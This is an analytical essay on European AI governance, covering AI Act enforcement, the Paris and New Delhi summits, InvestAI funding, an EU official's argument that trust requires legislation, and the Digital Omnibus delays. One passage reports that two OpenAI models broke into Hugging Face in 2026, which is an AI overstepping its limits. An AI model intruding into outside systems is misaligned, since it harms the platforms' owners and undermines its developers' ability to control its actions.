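The prospect of binding rules seems to have improved the frameworks somewhat. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, still thought the frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who decides.

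Enforcement of the AI Act started slowly. For the first year, the AI Office could receive information and hold compliance talks with providers, but it could not fine them. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, though it is less clear whether it covered this one.

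The AI Office has been more active since it gained its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, estimates that supervising general-purpose models will take at least 160 people by 2030.

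The public may also see less under the Code than under the Seoul commitments. The companies in Seoul promised to publish their frameworks, which let METR and Stelling and colleagues check them, but the Code's signatories must send theirs to the AI Office. If the Office publishes little of what it learns, outsiders will have to rely on its judgment of how well the measures work.

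## Paris 2025: from AI safety to AI action

Governments had warned about the dangers of advanced AI at Bletchley and in Seoul, but the Paris statement of February 2025 has only three sentences on safety. The EU endorsed it all the same, and von der Leyen told the summit that the time had come for action. Five months later, Heikkilä was still arguing, as he had in 2024, that people will take up AI only if they trust it.

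### What the governments signed

In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories list six priorities, including wider access to AI, less market concentration, better jobs and sustainability. They offered few concrete projects. A group of founding members launched a platform to support AI in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

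The signatories of the Paris statement said that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They praised the two earlier summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments, and said they would keep working on transparency and on risks to information integrity. They did not mention frontier AI, biological weapons, loss of human control or the testing of models before release, and they asked nothing new of developers.

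All 27 member states signed in their own names, whereas only a few had done so at Bletchley and in Seoul. The wording changed slightly after they authorised the EU's endorsement on 6 February. In the draft that the Council of the European Union sent out the next day, the signatories had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, but in the final text they only take note of discussions in other forums.

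### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused

The British government said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address the harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. It had signed other texts in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, and denied following the Trump administration. Twycross (2025), a British minister, gave the same reasons in a letter to another member of the House of Lords that July.

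The British government objected mainly to what the text left out. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with.

The United States gave no official reason, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. Its delegation objected to references to existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity), the environment and the United Nations, according to Torchio (2025) in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. The final text does not mention existential risk but keeps the other two subjects. The United States also reportedly disliked the language on inclusivity and diversity, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and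 International Studies in Washington.

Vice President JD Vance was much more open about American policy, saying in his speech that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety (Vance 2025, *Remarks*). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its General Data Protection Regulation.

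The two governments refused for different reasons. Britain wanted a stronger text on security, while the United States seems to have wanted less about the environment and the United Nations.

### Von der Leyen's speech and the €200 billion

Von der Leyen spoke right after Vance, who did not stay to listen, according to CSIS. She said earlier summits had laid "the groundwork for AI safety", but this one was "focused on action" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She wanted Europe to lead in applying AI to industry and rejected the idea that it had already lost the AI race. She did not return to the incident reports and alerts she had proposed at Bletchley.

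The groundwork was less complete than her contrast implied, because governments and most of the companies had not fully kept their Seoul promises.

She briefly defended the AI Act, saying that AI "needs the confidence of people and has to be safe" and that the Act gives 450 million people a single set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones. She then promised to cut red tape but didn't name any rule she would drop.

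Her main announcement was InvestAI, a plan to raise money for AI in Europe. The sums are easy to confuse, so it helps to set them out as she and the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) gave them:

| Sum | What it is |
|---|---|
| €150 billion | Pledges from companies and investors in the European AI Champions Initiative |
| €50 billion | The EU's addition through InvestAI |
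| €200 billion | The total of these two, which the EU aims to "mobilise" |
| €20 billion | A fund for AI gigafactories (very large computing centres), included in the €200 billion |
| €10 billion | Existing EU and national support for smaller centres, called AI Factories |

Private investors had therefore pledged three-quarters of the headline figure. The Commission's initial share would come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, its research fund, rather than from new spending. The gigafactory fund would pay for four sites, each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

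Commentators' totals differ because they count different things. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for a British defence think tank, describes a €200 billion "investment fund", but the fund is €20 billion. Torchio adds €58 billion of public money to the €150 billion, for a total of €208 billion. She gives no breakdown, but the extra €8 billion may be money for AI Factories that governments had announced earlier. President Macron separately announced €109 billion of private investment in France.

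The AI Office's programme included a more cautious item, a panel on the draft Code of Practice scheduled for 10 February, the day before the speech. According to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen participates in AI Action Summit to advance trustworthy AI* (2025), the Code would add no obligations to those already in the AI Act. The AI Office also ran a workshop on AI Factories on the same day.

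The speech and the panel are compatible, because the EU was promoting investment while working out the details of a binding law. The speech covered very little of the work on the law.

### Heikkilä's trust argument

Heikkilä's case for the AI Act barely changed over this period. In Geneva in May 2024 he called trust "the sine qua non for uptake" (a condition without which there is none) and uptake the sine qua non for benefits, as ITU quotes him. Back in Geneva on 10 July 2025, he repeated this and explained where the law came in: "we felt that for ensuring trust legislation was necessary", according to Digital Watch. The whole argument has three premises:

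1. People will trust AI only if there is legislation.
2. People will take up AI only if they trust it.
3. AI will bring benefits only if people take it up.

If all three premises are true, there can be no benefits without legislation. It does not follow that a law will create trust, or that trust will lead to use, because each premise is only about what is necessary. Heikkilä introduced the point about legislation with "for us", so he may have meant it to apply only to Europe.

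The Commission had used this reasoning well before the summits. When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, its digital chief, Margrethe Vestager, called trust "a must, not a nice-to-have" (quoted in the Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things*, 2022). Lucilla Sioli of the AI Office has described its innovation policy and its trust policy as "two sides of the same coin" in CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*. Von der Leyen's line about the confidence of people follows the same reasoning, although in Paris she said much less about confidence than about investment.

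### Do people need to trust AI to use it?

More than a billion people now use AI, although surveys report limited trust in it. Taken literally, the second premise is therefore false.

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe or a first draft can check the answer, and loses little if it is wrong. But people also get AI without really choosing it. At the July 2025 panel, Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal described Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly takes screenshots so that an AI model can answer questions about what the user has done. Signal blocked the screenshots because it thought many of its users would not understand what Recall was doing. Tiwari also said society's trust in AI was already falling.

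Heikkilä's defenders could reply that casual use is the wrong test. A hospital is responsible for its patients, who usually can't choose a different system. Distrust could stop it from buying diagnostic software, even if its doctors happily use a chatbot at home. Sasha Rubel of Amazon's cloud business, who moderated the panel, said that organisations around the world describe trust as a "blocker to AI adoption". She gave no figures, and her company sells AI services, but the claim is plausible. Von der Leyen also said in Paris that industry had only just begun to adopt AI in key sectors.

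But slow adoption at work could have other causes. The Commission was planning an AI skills academy and building computing centres for start-ups, so it evidently thought that skills and computing power were obstacles too. To show that trust matters more in a hospital than at home, researchers would have to compare similar organisations with the same budgets and skills but different levels of trust.

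The first premise, that trust needs legislation, has some support from Britain during the pandemic. According to TIGTech's *If ‘trust is a must’ what do AI regulators have to do?*, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, found that trust in the rules governing technology was the best predictor of whether people thought digital technology could help in the response to COVID-19. It was a much better predictor than how worried people were about the pandemic. But the finding was about people's opinions of technology, not their use of it, and it came before today's chatbots. A correlation also can't show that passing a law would raise trust.

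Signal is a counterexample to the strict version of the premise, that trust requires AI legislation. Tiwari said that people trust Signal with their most private information, and it did not need an AI law to earn that trust. Legislation is probably one source of trust among several, and it works only if people believe that someone enforces it. Heikkilä came close to saying this when he told the panel that trust depends on knowing how effective the measures are.

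The third premise is nearly true by definition, since nobody can benefit from a tool that isn't used. It is also the least informative of the three, because a company can adopt AI and gain nothing from it.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. Rules probably help uptake most where mistakes can do serious harm and the people affected did not choose the system, as in hiring or medicine. The AI Act classifies most of these uses as high-risk.

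### Too little safety, or too many rules?

Torchio's main criticism of the Paris summit was that its statement contained no substantial commitments to AI safety. In the RUSI commentary, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further, writing that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". He reported that companies' safety frameworks and emerging security threats had to be presented in hotels around the city, and that the new International AI Safety Report was presented in a back room.

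"Excised" is a little too strong, given the AI Office's panel on the Code, but the criticism of the statement itself is fair. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said of an early draft that nothing would hold back AI's potential more than "a failure in public confidence", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. Marcus was making essentially the same argument as Heikkilä, but against a text that the EU later endorsed.

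In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas called the change of subject a "welcome shift" from existential threats towards human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. Human rights and work are also closer to the AI Act's main concerns than Bletchley's agenda was.

The EU answered the safety critics by pointing to its own law. Von der Leyen told the summit that safety was the purpose of the AI Act and "in the interest of business", and the Code would deal with the most advanced models. This is a good answer for models on the EU market, but a weaker one for dangers that begin elsewhere and cross borders, which Ó hÉigeartaigh says the summits were meant to address.

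He did not want India, the next host, to try to restore Bletchley's agenda, and thought a smaller group of countries should handle security risks separately. Some European government officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on existing forums. That went further than Heikkilä's complaint about the number of forums.

Technology companies had the opposite complaint. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said in Paris that AI can't flourish under different rules in different countries and regions. In an article for *Le Monde*, Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Europeans to let innovators innovate. Von der Leyen could reply that the AI Act replaces 27 possible sets of rules with one, which answers Pichai within Europe but doesn't address the differences between Europe and the United States.

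According to Computer Weekly, Virkkunen agreed with industry that the EU had "too much overlapping regulation" and promised to reduce the administrative burden.

### New Delhi, February 2026

The EU also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at the next summit, which drew more endorsements than the Paris statement. Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations endorsing it, including the United States and China. The United Kingdom also endorsed it, according to MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026).

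The text was probably easier for Washington to accept. The version that the Council of the European Union sent to member states on 13 February does not mention the United Nations or existential risk, and its section on the environment is mostly about energy efficiency. All the initiatives in the text are voluntary. The signatories describe trustworthy AI as "foundational to building trust" and to maximising the benefits, which resembles the second half of Heikkilä's argument. They recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks rather than legislation.

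For the India AI Impact Summit, the AI Office planned two panels on the same two subjects as in Paris. One was about AI in public services and the other about the risks of advanced AI, including the Code of Practice, according to CADE's *EU AI Office to host two sessions at India AI Impact Summit*. Virkkunen was to speak at both, with Sioli moderating.

Virkkunen also launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to develop large European models, according to the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026). Governments at Bletchley had discussed frontier AI mainly as a source of danger, but by the New Delhi summit the EU was also promoting its development.

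### Does the Digital Omnibus fit the trust argument?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, by 16 months to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by 12 months to August 2028. It also added two prohibited practices, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The law firm Steptoe says that duties that already applied, including those for general-purpose models, stayed in place.

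The delay happened because companies need technical standards to show that a high-risk system complies, and these were late. The European Commission argued in its proposal that the late standards could raise compliance costs and slow innovation. It also proposed dropping the duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI, and having governments encourage this instead. The European Policy Centre's *AI literacy is not a luxury* (2026) warned that such simplification could undermine the EU's "trust-based approach".

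One can defend the delay using Heikkilä's own reasoning. The rules may not work well without usable standards. If companies and national authorities had to guess what compliance meant, checks would vary from country to country and people would have little reason to trust them.

But the EU postponed the rules for AI in hiring, education and law enforcement, where the argument that trust requires legislation is strongest. It went ahead with the duties for general-purpose models, which huge numbers of people already use without much trust. If that argument is right, the delay also holds back trust, uptake and benefits in those three areas.

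The Omnibus is consistent with the argument only if a confused start would have damaged trust more than going another 16 months without the rules. That is possible, but it depends on the standards being ready by December 2027. A second postponement would be much harder to defend as a way of building trust.
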